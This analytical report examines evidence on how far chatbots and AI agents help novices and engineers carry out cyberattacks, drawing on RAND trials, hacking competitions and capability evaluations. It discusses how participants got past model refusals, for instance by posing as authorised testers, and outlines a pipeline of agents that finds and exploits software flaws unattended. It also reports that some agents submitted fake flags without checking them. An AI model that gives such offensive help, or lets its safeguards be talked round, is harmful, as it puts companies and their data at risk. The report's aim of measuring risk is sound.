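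The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Participants with AI used leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used the models as chatbots, according to Sperisen and colleagues. They had eight hours for the harder challenges, compared with one hour per machine at Meta.

Practice cannot explain a difference between RAND's two groups, although it could in Meta's study, because RAND assigned participants at random and the control group never got the AI. But the groups contain different people, some better at hacking than others, and this adds noise that a crossover design would largely remove. A crossover would also have doubled the time each participant needed, and someone who has spent eight hours on one attack chain takes a lot of new knowledge into the next.

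The trial provides little evidence about which model helped most. If the 78 or so people with AI had split evenly among the five models, each would have had only about 16 users. The results are best read as an average over the chatbots available to the public in late 2025.

Aguirre and colleagues report results separately for novices and technical participants. Some of the technical participants had a background in cybersecurity, so the group was probably somewhat more skilled at hacking, on average, than ordinary engineering staff. Meta's "novices" were all comfortable with a Linux terminal, and many of them would probably have counted as technical in this trial. For an employer worried about its engineers, the technical participants' results are therefore more relevant, even though the novices' results are more striking.

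### The chains that almost nobody finished

When success is rare, it is easier to estimate how many extra people AI enables to succeed than how many times it multiplies their chance of success. Suppose that one of 78 people with AI finished a hard chain and none of 79 people without it did. These numbers are invented, but they are consistent with nearly everyone having failed. The ratio between the two success rates is undefined, because it involves dividing by zero. The difference is about 1 percentage point, with a 95 per cent interval from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 7. If the real numbers were similar, the trial rules out the possibility that chatbots enabled even one in ten of these participants to complete a hard chain they would otherwise have failed.

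AI may still have brought people closer to finishing, which a count of completions doesn't show. But an intruder who gets most of the way usually gets nothing. The participants who failed included technical people with some security background, so an ordinary engineer with a 2025 chatbot and a full working day would probably have failed too.

That protection could disappear quickly. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that researchers concentrate on bottleneck tasks, where a little more help could soon lead to more successful attacks. For example, an intruder with a 90 per cent chance at each of three steps and a 20 per cent chance at a fourth has a 15 per cent chance of completing all four. Raising one of the easy steps from 90 to 100 per cent increases that chance to 16 per cent, while adding the same 10 points to the hard step increases it to 22 per cent. Removing the bottleneck altogether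 raises it to 73 per cent. A model that is only slightly better overall can therefore make a large difference if it improves at the bottleneck. In RAND's own retest, which came out less than a month after the trial, agents solved all the challenges.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a similar result from a trial with 153 novices in a biology laboratory. In the group with AI, 5.2 per cent completed the whole sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the group with only the internet. A difference this small could easily be due to chance. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to wrong advice from the models, including several mistakes that the models of 2026 no longer make.

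### Eighteen points on the easiest chain

The strength of the evidence for the novices' 18-point gain depends on how many novices took part. If they made up half of the participants, there would have been about 39 in each group. The gain would then amount to seven people if, for example, 23 of the 39 finished with AI (59 per cent) and 16 of the 39 without it (41 per cent). Of these figures, only the 18-point difference comes from the trial.

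The standard error measures how much such a difference would typically vary if researchers repeated the trial with new participants:

standard error = √(0.41 × 0.59 ÷ 39 + 0.59 × 0.41 ÷ 39) ≈ 0.11, or 11 points

The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 22 points, in each direction, so it runs from −4 to +40. That ranges from AI slightly reducing the novices' chance of finishing to AI raising it by 40 points, which would be alarming. The p-value is about 0.11, so the researchers would have to report that the result is not statistically significant.

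Yet given these numbers, someone who began with no opinion about the size or direction of the effect would put the probability that AI helped at about 95 per cent. They should be much less sure that the effect was large.

If the true uplift were exactly 18 points, a trial of this size would still miss it nearly two times in three. The number of people needed for a reliable trial follows from a standard formula:

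people per group ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.41 × 0.59 + 0.59 × 0.41) ÷ 0.18² ≈ 117

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent threshold for significance, and the 0.84 from the aim of detecting a real effect 80 per cent of the time. A slightly more exact calculation gives 120 novices per group, or 240 in total, far more than the 157 people of all skill levels in the trial. Under the stricter significance threshold of 0.005, each group would need about 200.

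Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting small effects takes many more participants. Halving the uplift to 9 points roughly quadruples the required group size, to nearly 500 people. With 39 people per group, a trial would reliably detect only effects of about 31 points or more, such as a rise in the completion rate from about a third to two thirds, which most people would notice without a trial.

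The assumption that about half the novices finished also matters, because a difference between success rates is most uncertain when the rates are near 50 per cent. If 2 of 39 novices had finished without AI and 9 of 39 with it, the difference would again be 18 percentage points, but the interval would run from about 3 to 33 and exclude zero. Aguirre and colleagues describe their completion estimates as generally insignificant, which suggests that the completion rate without AI was higher than in this example or that the trial had fewer novices.

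### Novices and technical participants

On the easiest chain, the novices gained 18 points and the technical participants gained 5, which narrowed the gap between them by 13 points. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that this may reflect skill-levelling, a pattern in other studies in which AI helps the least skilled people most.

The trial provides almost no evidence on whether novices gain more than technical people. With 39 people in each of the four groups and success rates near 50 per cent, the 95 per cent interval for the 13-point difference between their gains runs from −18 to +44. This difference is even less certain than the novices' gain because it combines the errors of two estimates. Researchers would need about 460 people per group, or more than 1,800 in total, to detect a difference of that size reliably.

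Even if the pattern is real, the novices may have gained more percentage points simply because they had more failures to prevent. Suppose 85 per cent of technical participants could finish the easiest chain without AI and 90 per cent with it. Their failure rate would fall from 15 to 10 per cent, a drop of a third. In the earlier example, the novices' failure rate fell from 59 to 41 per cent, also a drop of nearly a third. AI would then have prevented about the same share of failures in both groups.

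The uplift figure alone does not show which of these possibilities is true, and they have different implications for an employer. If most technical people could already complete the chain unaided, the small uplift should not reassure the employer, because lack of skill was not protecting it from attacks of that difficulty. If few of them could, and AI added only 5 points, then lack of skill still provided most of its protection against such attacks, even with the chatbots of 2025.

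The 5-point figure is also very imprecise. With 39 technical participants per group and success rates near 50 per cent, its confidence interval would run from a loss of 17 points to a gain of 27. The figure averages over people with and without a security background, so the uplift for ordinary engineers could have been closer to the novices'.

None of these comparisons shows whether AI makes people as good as experts. The trial studied lower-skilled attackers, and narrowing the gap between novices and technical participants is a much smaller gain than matching a professional intruder.

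### Help with getting started

AI helped novices most on the first questions of the attack chains. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, as opposed to an "execution" boost, which would help throughout. They think AI gave people some mixture of basic skills and motivation to continue.

We cannot tell these two kinds of help apart by counting who finished. In the invented example below, 59 per cent of novices with AI and 41 per cent of novices without it answer all five questions of a chain. The table shows the percentage of novices left after each question, under two accounts of what AI does.

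| After question | With AI | Without AI, if AI helps only with question 1 | Without AI, if AI helps equally with every question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 63% | 84% |
| 2 | 81% | 56% | 70% |
| 3 | 73% | 51% | 59% |
| 4 | 66% | 46% | 49% |
| 5 | 59% | 41% | 41% |

If AI helps only with getting started, the gap starts at 27 points and shrinks to 18 as people from both groups drop out. If AI helps equally throughout, the gap starts at 6 points and grows to 18. RAND found the strongest uplift on the first questions, which looks more like the first case.

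Results on later questions are harder to interpret because the people who reach them are no longer a random sample. Suppose 60 of 100 novices get past the first question without AI. With AI, 60 similar novices get past it, along with 30 weaker ones. On the second question, the stronger novices succeed 90 per cent of the time with or without AI. The weaker ones succeed 60 per cent of the time with AI and would succeed only 30 per cent of the time without it. The success rate on the second question is then 80 per cent in the AI group and 90 per cent in the control group, so AI appears to do harm even though it helped the weaker novices and hurt nobody. Uplift in execution could therefore be larger than a question-by-question comparison suggests.

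A volunteer who gets stuck on the first question of an exercise loses little by giving up. If AI mainly kept such people going, it would do less for an intruder who was already determined. However, it might make more people determined in the first place. Aguirre and colleagues advise company security teams to prepare for attackers who persist longer because of AI, and to keep fixing known vulnerabilities. They also advise AI developers to avoid enabling new would-be attackers as they continue to develop advanced cyber capabilities.

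Engineers need less help getting started than novices, because they can already use a command line, read error messages and find their way around a server. If the 2025 chatbots mostly helped people get started, engineers should have gained less than novices, as the technical participants apparently did. Engineers lack knowledge of how to exploit a weakness once they have found one, and the trial found little sign that chatbots supplied it.

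### The speed of those who finished

Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. Aguirre and colleagues say that the novices' speed-up was not statistically significant, so the data are compatible with no speed-up. If the uncertainty is symmetrical on a ratio scale, the data are also compatible with AI making novices nearly five times faster (2.2 × 2.2).

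A larger trial would reduce this uncertainty, but it would not fix a more basic problem with the comparison of speeds. Although random assignment made the two groups of novices comparable at the start, the comparison uses only those who finished. AI may have affected which novices finished, so the finishers in the two groups may not be comparable.

Comparing the times of only those who finished can make AI look worse than it is. Suppose that ten quick novices finish in two hours without AI and in one hour with it. Ten slower novices finish only if they have AI, and take five hours. The average finisher then takes two hours without AI and three hours with it. AI appears to slow people down, although it doubled the speed of the quick novices and enabled the slower ones to finish.

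The bias can also make AI look more helpful than it is. Suppose that without AI, ten novices finish in two hours and ten others in six, for an average of four. With AI, the quick ones still take two hours, but the slow ones follow bad advice and never finish. The average among those who finish falls to two hours, so AI seems to have doubled people's speed, although it only made half of them fail. Novices completed the easiest chain more often with AI, which makes such a strong effect unlikely there, but AI could still have caused some people to fail while enabling more people to finish.

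Researchers can avoid the problem by keeping everyone in the comparison. They could report what share of each whole group had finished after one hour, two hours and so on, counting people who never finished as unfinished throughout. Meta's log-rank test also kept everyone in. The figure of 2.2 leaves out people who didn't finish, so it is weak evidence that AI would make any given novice faster.

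### How much refusals got in the way

Half of the roughly 78 participants with AI had a model refuse to answer at least once. Of those, 40 per cent (about 16 people) needed three or more follow-ups, which made them less efficient. The other four fifths of the AI group either met no refusal or got past it with fewer follow-ups.

Half the group worked on offensive hacking exercises without a single refusal, which is perhaps the more surprising figure. Their questions about a practice machine would often look the same as those of a student or a professional tester, and a provider that refused all such questions would lose many legitimate users. An insider could describe an attack on their employer as an authorised test, and the model would have little way to check.

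The trial does not show how much higher uplift would have been without refusals, but a rough calculation gives some limits. If the fifth of participants who needed three or more follow-ups got no benefit from AI, the 18-point average gain came entirely from the other four fifths, and without refusals it would have been 18 ÷ 0.8, or about 23 points. If the half who met any refusal got no benefit, it would have been 18 ÷ 0.5, or 36 points. Both figures assume that novices met refusals as often as technical participants and would otherwise have benefited equally. The second case is extreme, since many people got an answer after one or two more attempts. Refusals therefore probably reduced the novices' gain on the easiest chain by a few points, and the main obstacle on the harder chains was probably something else.

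Refusals seem to have mattered even less in biology. Scale AI, which took part in the computer-based experiment by Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), reports that refusals did not appear to keep participants from most of the relevant information.

Measuring how much the safeguards affected participants' success would require randomly assigning some of them to the same model without safeguards. Comparing the RAND participants who met refusals with those who did not could be misleading. Someone who gets further into an attack has more reason to ask for working exploit code, which a model is more likely to refuse, so the people with the most refusals could also be the most successful. Meta gave all its volunteers an unmoderated model, while RAND's participants used commercial models that refused some requests, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the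 safeguards.

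## Hacking competitions with AI assistance

RAND's trial compared people with and without a chatbot, but success rates alone do not explain why a chatbot helps some people and not others. Competitions are better suited to studying why, because organisers can record every message that competitors send to the AI. However, uplift is harder to measure in competitions because competitors usually choose whether and how to use AI.

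Researchers from IBM and William & Mary, an American university, recorded the messages that participants sent to AI models during a 24-hour competition on campus. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, they conclude that participants often limited the results more than the models did, because many wrote poor prompts or left out information the model needed. An agent working alone with one of the same models scored enough points for second place and cost $96.32 to run.

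### What people asked the chatbot to do

Of the 95 competitors, 41 joined the study. Nearly all were university students, three quarters of them in computer science or cybersecurity, and 17 had never entered a CTF before. The researchers classed 22 participants as having low expertise, based on their self-rated knowledge of the relevant areas of security. Many of these 22 could probably program, which puts them between complete novices and ordinary engineers.

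The 17 challenges were new, and participants could use a chatbot to access three of Anthropic's models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The logs contain 2,299 messages from conversations with 38 people. Everyone in the study had access to AI, so the results show who used it well but not how much it helped overall.

Before the competition, four in five participants expected to work with the AI by trial and error, but they most often pasted in the whole challenge with an instruction such as "solve this". Most had said they preferred to understand a command before running it, but they rejected fewer than 1 per cent of the model's suggestions. Participants took a median of 23 seconds to reply with the output of a suggested command. The person who wrote the challenges reviewed some of the logs and thought that participants had become little more than an interface between the model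 and the computer.

People with more AI experience encountered fewer errors and succeeded at 62 per cent of the tasks they gave the model, compared with 27 per cent for those with less. About nine in ten refusals were to people with little AI experience, one of whom asked the model directly for a target's social security number. Half of RAND's participants who had AI also encountered a refusal, and better phrasing might have avoided some of those.

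Some of the weakest participants gave the model the same challenge repeatedly, hoping for a better answer, which the researchers call "answer shopping". Repeated attempts can be a good strategy. If each had an independent 27 per cent chance of success, three attempts would succeed at least once 61 per cent of the time. But these participants added no new information and stayed in the same conversation, where the model's earlier mistakes could influence its next answer. The main text gives a success rate of 13 per cent, but the appendix defines the same figure as a failure rate, so it is unclear how often answer shopping worked.

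On harder challenges, people with little hacking knowledge often left out important context at the start and then spent many messages pursuing a wrong idea. When they ran out of ideas, some asked for the flag. Stronger participants told the model what they had noticed. One high-scoring team pointed out that a server's replies seemed to be deliberately delayed. High-scoring teams also tended to delegate whole challenges to the model early, which won them the easy points, and then split the harder ones into smaller tasks. Lower-scoring teams delegated more as the competition went on.

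A few beginners did much better. User 21, who reported no experience in any area of the competition, kept asking the model to explain things and used the answers to give it better tasks. User 21 solved several challenges and finished with the second-highest score among participants with no experience. They said they could not have solved some of these without AI, and that their greatest limitation was not knowing what to ask.

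The researchers also report that 64 per cent of people with low hacking expertise but high AI expertise achieved intermediate or high scores. Two problems weaken this evidence. Their table of participants seems to allow for only about three such people, which is inconsistent with the percentage. They also measured AI expertise by how many security challenges people said they had already solved with AI, so the measure partly reflects hacking experience.

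### The agent that would have come second

The researchers ran four agents on the same challenges, pairing each agent with each of the three models that participants could use, and allowed up to three attempts per challenge. The best combination, a company's proprietary agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 12 of the 17 challenges in about four hours of running time and scored 4,900 of the 7,700 available points.

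The agent's developers say they told it only to "solve the challenge", much as the novices did, so poor prompting cannot explain the whole difference. But the agent had built-in instructions to plan ahead and could install tools as needed, whereas participants had a chatbot. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of having a person in charge from the effect of using a chatbot instead of an agent. An engineer can avoid the chatbot's limitations by using an agent.

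That agent does not have to be a specialised hacking tool. Claude Code, which many software engineers use for ordinary programming, solved 11 challenges with the same model and would have placed third. The researchers tried six versions of its instructions and reported the best result, so this score is somewhat inflated. Two agents designed for CTFs solved only seven and three challenges with that model, apparently because they restricted which tools it could use.

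Human expertise still helped. The proprietary agent's developers returned to the five challenges it had failed and solved two of them by giving it occasional help. This raised its score to 5,700 points, which would have won the competition. In one case, the agent had used up its budget trying to start a program that needed a graphical display. A person with reverse engineering experience told it to study the code instead, supplied a password list that a firewall had blocked, and got it to inspect more of the program. A novice might not have recognised that the agent was stuck. The developers also had the advantage of knowing which challenges the agent had failed.

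After the competition, participants expected less from AI, citing flawed reasoning, invented information and code that did not work. Yet agents using the same models beat most of the human teams.

Organisers can underestimate AI too. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues, 2026) describes a beginners' event whose organisers had told the researchers that language models were not much help. After the event, the researchers' own agent solved 20 of the challenges in under ten minutes, so such events may no longer distinguish between competitors who use agents.

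### Hack The Box's comparison of 1,078 teams

Hack The Box, the training website whose machines Meta used, ran a much larger competition called NeuroGrid in November 2025. Over 72 hours, 120 teams with AI agents and 958 human-only teams attempted 36 challenges. People supervised the agents, so the results show how people and AI performed together.

Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It’s 2025* compares how often the two kinds of team solved each challenge:

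| Teams included | AI-assisted solve rate as a multiple of the human-only rate |
|---|---|
| All active teams | 3.2 |
| Top 25% | 2.84 |
| Top 10% | 2.3 |
| Top 5% | 1.69 |

These figures average the ratios for individual challenges, so challenges that few people solved count heavily. Suppose AI teams solve one challenge 40 per cent of the time and human-only teams solve it 20 per cent of the time, while on another challenge the rates are 5 and 1 per cent. The ratios are 2 and 5, which average 3.5, although the AI teams solve only about 2.1 times as many challenges overall.

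Hack The Box also reports average solve rates of 27 per cent for AI teams and 16 per cent for human-only teams, apparently counting only teams that solved at least one challenge. Including the teams that solved nothing would lower these rates to about 20 and 7 per cent, a difference of roughly 12 percentage points when calculated from the unrounded figures.

The teams chose whether to compete with AI, so none of these differences measures uplift. An AI team had to connect an agent to the competition, which casual entrants were probably less likely to do. More than half of the human-only teams solved nothing, compared with just over a quarter of the AI teams. Some of that gap may come from commitment or technical skill that the AI teams would have had anyway. On the other hand, some human-only teams may have secretly used AI.

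The table sorts teams by their results in the competition, not by their skill beforehand, so it doesn't establish that AI helps the least skilled most. Hack The Box describes the comparison of all teams as evidence about "early career" staff, but a low-ranked team could consist of experts who left after an hour. If the percentages apply separately to each kind of team, the top 5 per cent includes only six AI teams.

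The ratio also has less room to grow among strong teams. If human-only teams solve 60 per cent of the challenges, the ratio cannot exceed 1.67, even if AI teams solve all of them. The best human-only team still did better than the best AI team. It solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI team solved 32, and there were three that no AI team solved.

Accounts disagree on whether AI teams were faster than human-only teams overall. Hack The Box reports that, among teams that solved challenges, AI teams were 43 per cent faster by the median time for each challenge. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes them as slightly slower on average. SecurityBrief US's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) adds that weaker AI teams were 12.5 per cent slower than comparable human-only teams and often got stuck in unproductive loops.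 The answer probably depends on the kind of average and which teams it includes. All three accounts agree that the best AI teams were several times faster than the best human-only teams.

Hack The Box sells cybersecurity training to companies, and its report advises them to train staff in both security and the use of AI. It therefore had a commercial reason to emphasise both the power of AI and the need for skilled people to direct it, though this does not make its figures wrong. Its later brief, *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*, is more careful about cause and effect. At the company's 2026 competition for corporate security teams, 17 of the top 25 teams had an account for an AI agent, but the brief acknowledges that this does not prove that agents made them better.

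### One engineer's year with an agent

A study at the University of Klagenfurt in Austria had one participant, but she closely resembles the engineer an employer might worry about. She was a computer science student with about six years of work in systems operation and engineering. She had taken one university course in security and had never tried penetration testing, the authorised hacking of systems to find their weaknesses.

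*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* describes how she learned, over nearly a year, to use an open-source agent framework called Cybersecurity AI. She practised on beginners' challenges and then attempted five from Austria's national competition. The researchers compared her results with those of people who had tried the same challenges the year before, 29 of whom answered a survey.

| Challenge | Her time | Average time in survey | Her attempts | Average attempts in survey |
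|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorpoFeed | 7 h | 1.8 h | 19 | 4.4 |
| Cyber-Gateway | 1 h | 0.8 h | 5 | 1.7 |
| Nokia | 1 h | 2.3 h | 5 | 2.7 |
| 60-seconds-to-flag | 4 h | 7.7 h | 10 | 5.0 |
| KDF_Dream | Unsolved after 10 h | 3.3 h | 20 | 2.3 |

She solved four of the five, including 60-seconds-to-flag, a reverse engineering challenge that the organisers rated as hard. She was faster than average on two but needed more attempts than average on all of them, which would make an insider easier to catch. The agent let her try ideas quickly, one every 12 to 30 minutes. But on CorpoFeed, the agent could not operate a standard debugger properly, so she had to do part of the work by hand.

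The comparison with other competitions is rough. Some challenges had as few as four respondents, who reported their own times. Most respondents had also used AI in their work, though few had used agents. The student was an author of the study, and nobody measured what she could have done without AI. She mostly used Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are much weaker than the models of late 2026. The study shows that an engineer with older AI and plenty of patience could solve challenges from a national competition, but she may also have learned a good deal about hacking over the year.

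At first, she found hacking intimidating and did not know where to start. The agent gave her an overview of possible approaches and broke the work into steps, much like the help with getting started that RAND's novices seem to have received. By the end, she reported that she could do beginner-level tasks by herself but might need help with advanced techniques.

### Different degrees of automation

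New York University runs competitions in which every team uses AI but chooses how much to automate. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao et al., 2026) compares 22 teams that attempted the same 16 challenges over ten days in 2025. The 17 teams that directed a language model step by step solved an average of 2.7 challenges. Two teams with autonomous agents averaged 5.5, and three that combined the two approaches averaged 7.7.

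This ordering fits the William & Mary results, where the agent did better with occasional human help than by itself. But five teams is a small sample, and the best of the 17 solved eight challenges, only one fewer than the best team overall. Xi and colleagues warn that teams with more automation probably also had more security experience and engineering skill, so the difference may not come from automation. The comparison also leaves out teams that took part but had no valid solution, and these may have been spread unevenly across the three approaches.

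The researchers had GPT-5.2 classify 48 conversations from teams working step by step. It classified 29 of them (60 per cent) as ones in which the AI led the problem-solving. Human reviewers checked 15 classifications and agreed with 12. The conversations led by AI averaged fewer than two exchanges, while those in which people and AI reasoned together averaged about ten. Xi and colleagues see the short conversations as a sign that students were not learning much. However, a conversation can also be short because the model solved the challenge immediately, which would help an intruder even if it taught a student little.

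In a separate competition for beginners, 18 teams had five weeks to build their own agents, with tutorials and an instructor's help. All but one built a simple agent around a single model. The challenges were easy, and the organisers had already checked that ChatGPT could solve them. Still, if beginners can build an agent with some teaching, software engineers could presumably do so without much trouble.

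### Performance with AI and skill without it

People who get better results with AI have not necessarily become better hackers. Carnegie Mellon University has run picoCTF, one of the largest hacking competitions for students, since 2013. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) analysed its data from 2021 to 2026. The 2026 competition alone had 14,286 participants.

The share of active first-time participants who solved at least one hard challenge rose from between 20 and 26 per cent in 2021, 2023 and 2024 to nearly half in 2026. Nearly a quarter solved three or more in 2026, compared with 6 per cent in 2021. The median time before anyone solved a hard challenge fell from about 40 minutes in 2025 to 5 minutes in 2026.

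The data do not show who used AI, but Kearns and colleagues consider AI use the most plausible explanation for the change. They argue that the challenges were no easier and that leaked solutions would have produced a later burst of correct answers from weaker teams. The change was large and sudden enough to make AI a convincing explanation, although some newcomers may also have used it to learn more beforehand.

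Returning students appear to have fared worse. Of the 800 who competed in both 2021 and 2022, 84 per cent improved their position relative to the rest of the field, compared with 41 per cent of the 3,824 whose second competition came after 2023. Kearns and colleagues write in a summary of the research that returning students improved at nearly half the earlier rate, even after accounting for how long they had used the platform.

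That wording is stronger than the data justify, because they measure how many students moved up the ranking, not how much they learned. A student who beats 60 per cent of the field by solving ten challenges will fall in the ranking if she solves 15 the next year but half the field solves 16. Since newcomers improved so much, many returning students could have become more skilled and still fallen in the ranking. The earlier figure also depends on a single pair of years, and an expanded track for beginners made 2022 unusual. Kearns and colleagues acknowledge the effect of a stronger field but doubt that it explains the whole gap. Their data are consistent with AI harming learning but do not establish it.

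More direct evidence comes from programming. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* cites an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which hints from a language model helped beginners fix their code, but the advantage disappeared when the hints stopped.

Some picoCTF participants did not check their AI's work. They told the organisers that their agents had found fake flags on websites and submitted these as answers. The organisers also recorded automated scans and wrong answers arriving faster than a person could have sent them.

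For an insider who keeps access to the AI, performance with it matters more than lasting skill. Stolen files are worth just as much to an insider who could not have taken them without the model. Lasting skill matters if the provider closes the insider's account, the model refuses to continue, or the target is on a network where the insider cannot use AI. It also helps people notice when the model is wrong, but their performance with AI already reflects that benefit. Evidence that people who rely on AI learn less is therefore little reassurance to an employer.

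## AI agents in the hands of non-experts

In RAND's trial, almost nobody finished the harder attack chains, even with a chatbot and eight hours. In June 2026, Sperisen and colleagues, from the same team, published a retest in which AI agents solved every challenge from that trial, each in under an hour. This suggests that an ordinary engineer could now complete the chains by installing a program and telling it what to do, although no engineers or novices took part in the retest.

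### RAND's retest

Sperisen and colleagues used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with the company's publicly available Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. All the challenges together cost less than $20. The researchers gave the agents simple instructions that contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only occasionally to work around programs that had stopped responding.

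One model built on progress another model had made on the same target, which saved it time and money. Sperisen and colleagues see this as a warning to companies that clean up incompletely after an intrusion, because an agent could continue from where the last intruder stopped. It also means that at least one model had an easier task than the volunteers, who presumably started from a clean machine.

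Solving every challenge does not prove that the agents are reliable. For example, if each of the two models had solved each of the three chains once, the six successes would still be compatible with a true success rate of about 60 per cent. Unreliability hardly matters on a practice machine, since another attempt costs a few dollars.

### What the retest changes about the human trial

RAND's volunteers may have failed on the harder chains either because AI could not supply the necessary skills, or because it could supply them but not through a 2025 chatbot operated by a novice. The retest shows that 2026 models can supply those skills.

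A person using a chatbot has to enter every command themselves, and may mistype one or fail to report the part of the output that matters. If an attack takes 100 commands, and each has a 1 per cent chance of an error that ruins the attempt, the attack succeeds only about 37 per cent of the time, even if the model's advice is perfect. An agent reads the whole output itself and can correct a mistyped command within seconds.

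The models had also improved since the trial, so the retest does not show how much of the difference came from using agents. At the William & Mary competition, an agent beat most of the people using the same models as chatbots, which suggests that running a model as an agent makes a considerable difference. If the models of 2025 could already have solved RAND's harder chains as agents, the trial underestimated the danger at the time.

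The trial was out of date when Aguirre and colleagues published it in May 2026. Its last sessions took place in January, and Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February. The trial's finding that novices could not finish the harder chains could reassure employers only about the older tool, which people no longer had to use.

The retest is not an uplift trial, because it had no human participants to compare with and without an agent. The people who started the agents were researchers who had already run a trial on the same challenges. They knew that each challenge had a solution and roughly what progress looked like. They could also recognise a hung process, which can be difficult because a scan of a large network can look frozen while it is working normally. Someone who can't tell the difference may stop a working process or wait for hours on a hung one.

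Sperisen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people without any security expertise can solve all the challenges in under an hour if they can install Claude Code. They accept that some non-technical users may find the installation daunting, although a chatbot can help. Installation is hardly an obstacle for software engineers, since many use such agents at work and they regularly deal with stuck processes. The conclusion is therefore more likely to hold for engineers than for the novices it mentions.

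A controlled trial could test this with few people, because almost nobody finishes the harder chains unaided. If five engineers with agents all finished and five without AI all failed, chance would produce a result that extreme less than 1 per cent of the time. RAND would have needed about 240 novices to reliably detect the much smaller effect of chatbots.

### An exploit by morning

Practice challenges are much easier than up-to-date commercial software. Opus 4.6 solved every challenge in RAND's retest, but its success rate was near zero when Anthropic tested whether it could develop exploits (programs that use a flaw to attack a system) by itself. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one such test on the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 turned flaws it had found in the browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits only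 twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026, the model produced 181 working exploits.

Carlini and colleagues also write that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to look for remote code execution vulnerabilities overnight. These flaws let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine over a network, and they are among the most valuable an intruder can find. By the next morning, the model had produced a complete, working exploit.

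The non-experts may have used a set-up like the one Carlini and colleagues describe for their own searches. It runs the software, alongside its source code, in a container with no internet access. The model first ranks every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting bug. Separate agents then start on the most promising files, with an instruction that amounts to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." Each agent reads the code, guesses where a flaw might be and runs the program to test the guess. If it finds something, it writes a report with a demonstration exploit, and a final agent judges whether the bug is real and important. The user doesn't need to know what a vulnerability looks like.

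The anecdote is weak evidence of uplift. Carlini and colleagues do not say alongside it how many engineers tried, how many nights they spent or how often they found no result in the morning. They also do not compare these engineers with others who lacked the model. The anecdote shows that such a result is possible, but not whether it happens on most nights or only rarely.

The chance of success depends heavily on the number of attempts, as another example from Carlini and colleagues shows. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, in a run that cost less than $50. But Anthropic could not have known in advance which run would succeed, and it made about a thousand, for almost $20,000 in total. These runs also produced several dozen other findings. If about one run in 25 finds something, an engineer who starts one run a night will wait nearly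 a month on average for a finding. An engineer who starts 100 runs at once, for about $2,000, has a 98 per cent chance of at least one finding by morning, although a finding is not yet a working exploit.

Anthropic's engineers also had advantages that most engineers lack. They work for the company that makes the agent, probably use it every day and have security specialists for colleagues. They also had access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic initially restricted to selected companies and open-source developers. Most employers did not have to worry about an engineer with such a model in April 2026, but AI companies did, because their staff may be able to use a model before anyone outside can.

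### What agents achieve alone

UK AISI tests models without a human partner on short hacking tasks, which it grades by the experience a person would typically need to solve them. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, defines four levels and uses 70 tasks from a larger set:

| Level | Experience a person would typically need | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
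| Technical non-expert | A technical background but little security experience | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1–3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

The best models could complete apprentice-level tasks in 2023 and started to complete expert-level ones in 2025, according to the institute's Frontier AI Trends Report. By spring 2026, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 per cent of expert-level tasks in the institute's advanced set, Digital Watch reports. Mythos Preview passed 68.6 per cent, GPT-5.4 passed 52.4 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 48.6 per cent. GPT-5.5's lead over Mythos Preview means little, because it is less than a quarter of one task if the advanced set also had about eight expert tasks.

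Both leading models were close to the limit of what the institute's short tasks could measure. They solved nearly 100 per cent of the longest tasks in its narrow test suite, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In November 2025, the institute estimated that the length of task models could handle was doubling every eight months. It later cut its estimate of the doubling time roughly in half, and the two models then exceeded that faster trend.

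These levels describe the difficulty of tasks, but CyberScoop, a news site about cybersecurity, applied them to users. It reported that Mythos Preview had raised the ceiling of "technical non-experts and apprentice-level users" and narrowed the gap between them. UK AISI charted the model's own success rates, and no non-experts or apprentices took part. A model that solves 70 per cent of expert-level tasks may let a beginner do the same, or the beginner may fail to set it up, so the figures don't measure how much the model helps users.

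The institute's newest test comes much closer to an attack on a real company. In November 2026, the institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took five months to design, build and secure. According to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network had stronger security controls than the institute's earlier practice networks and, unlike them, no deliberate route to the goal. The models had to find a way in that the designers had not planned.

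| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 h | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 h | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

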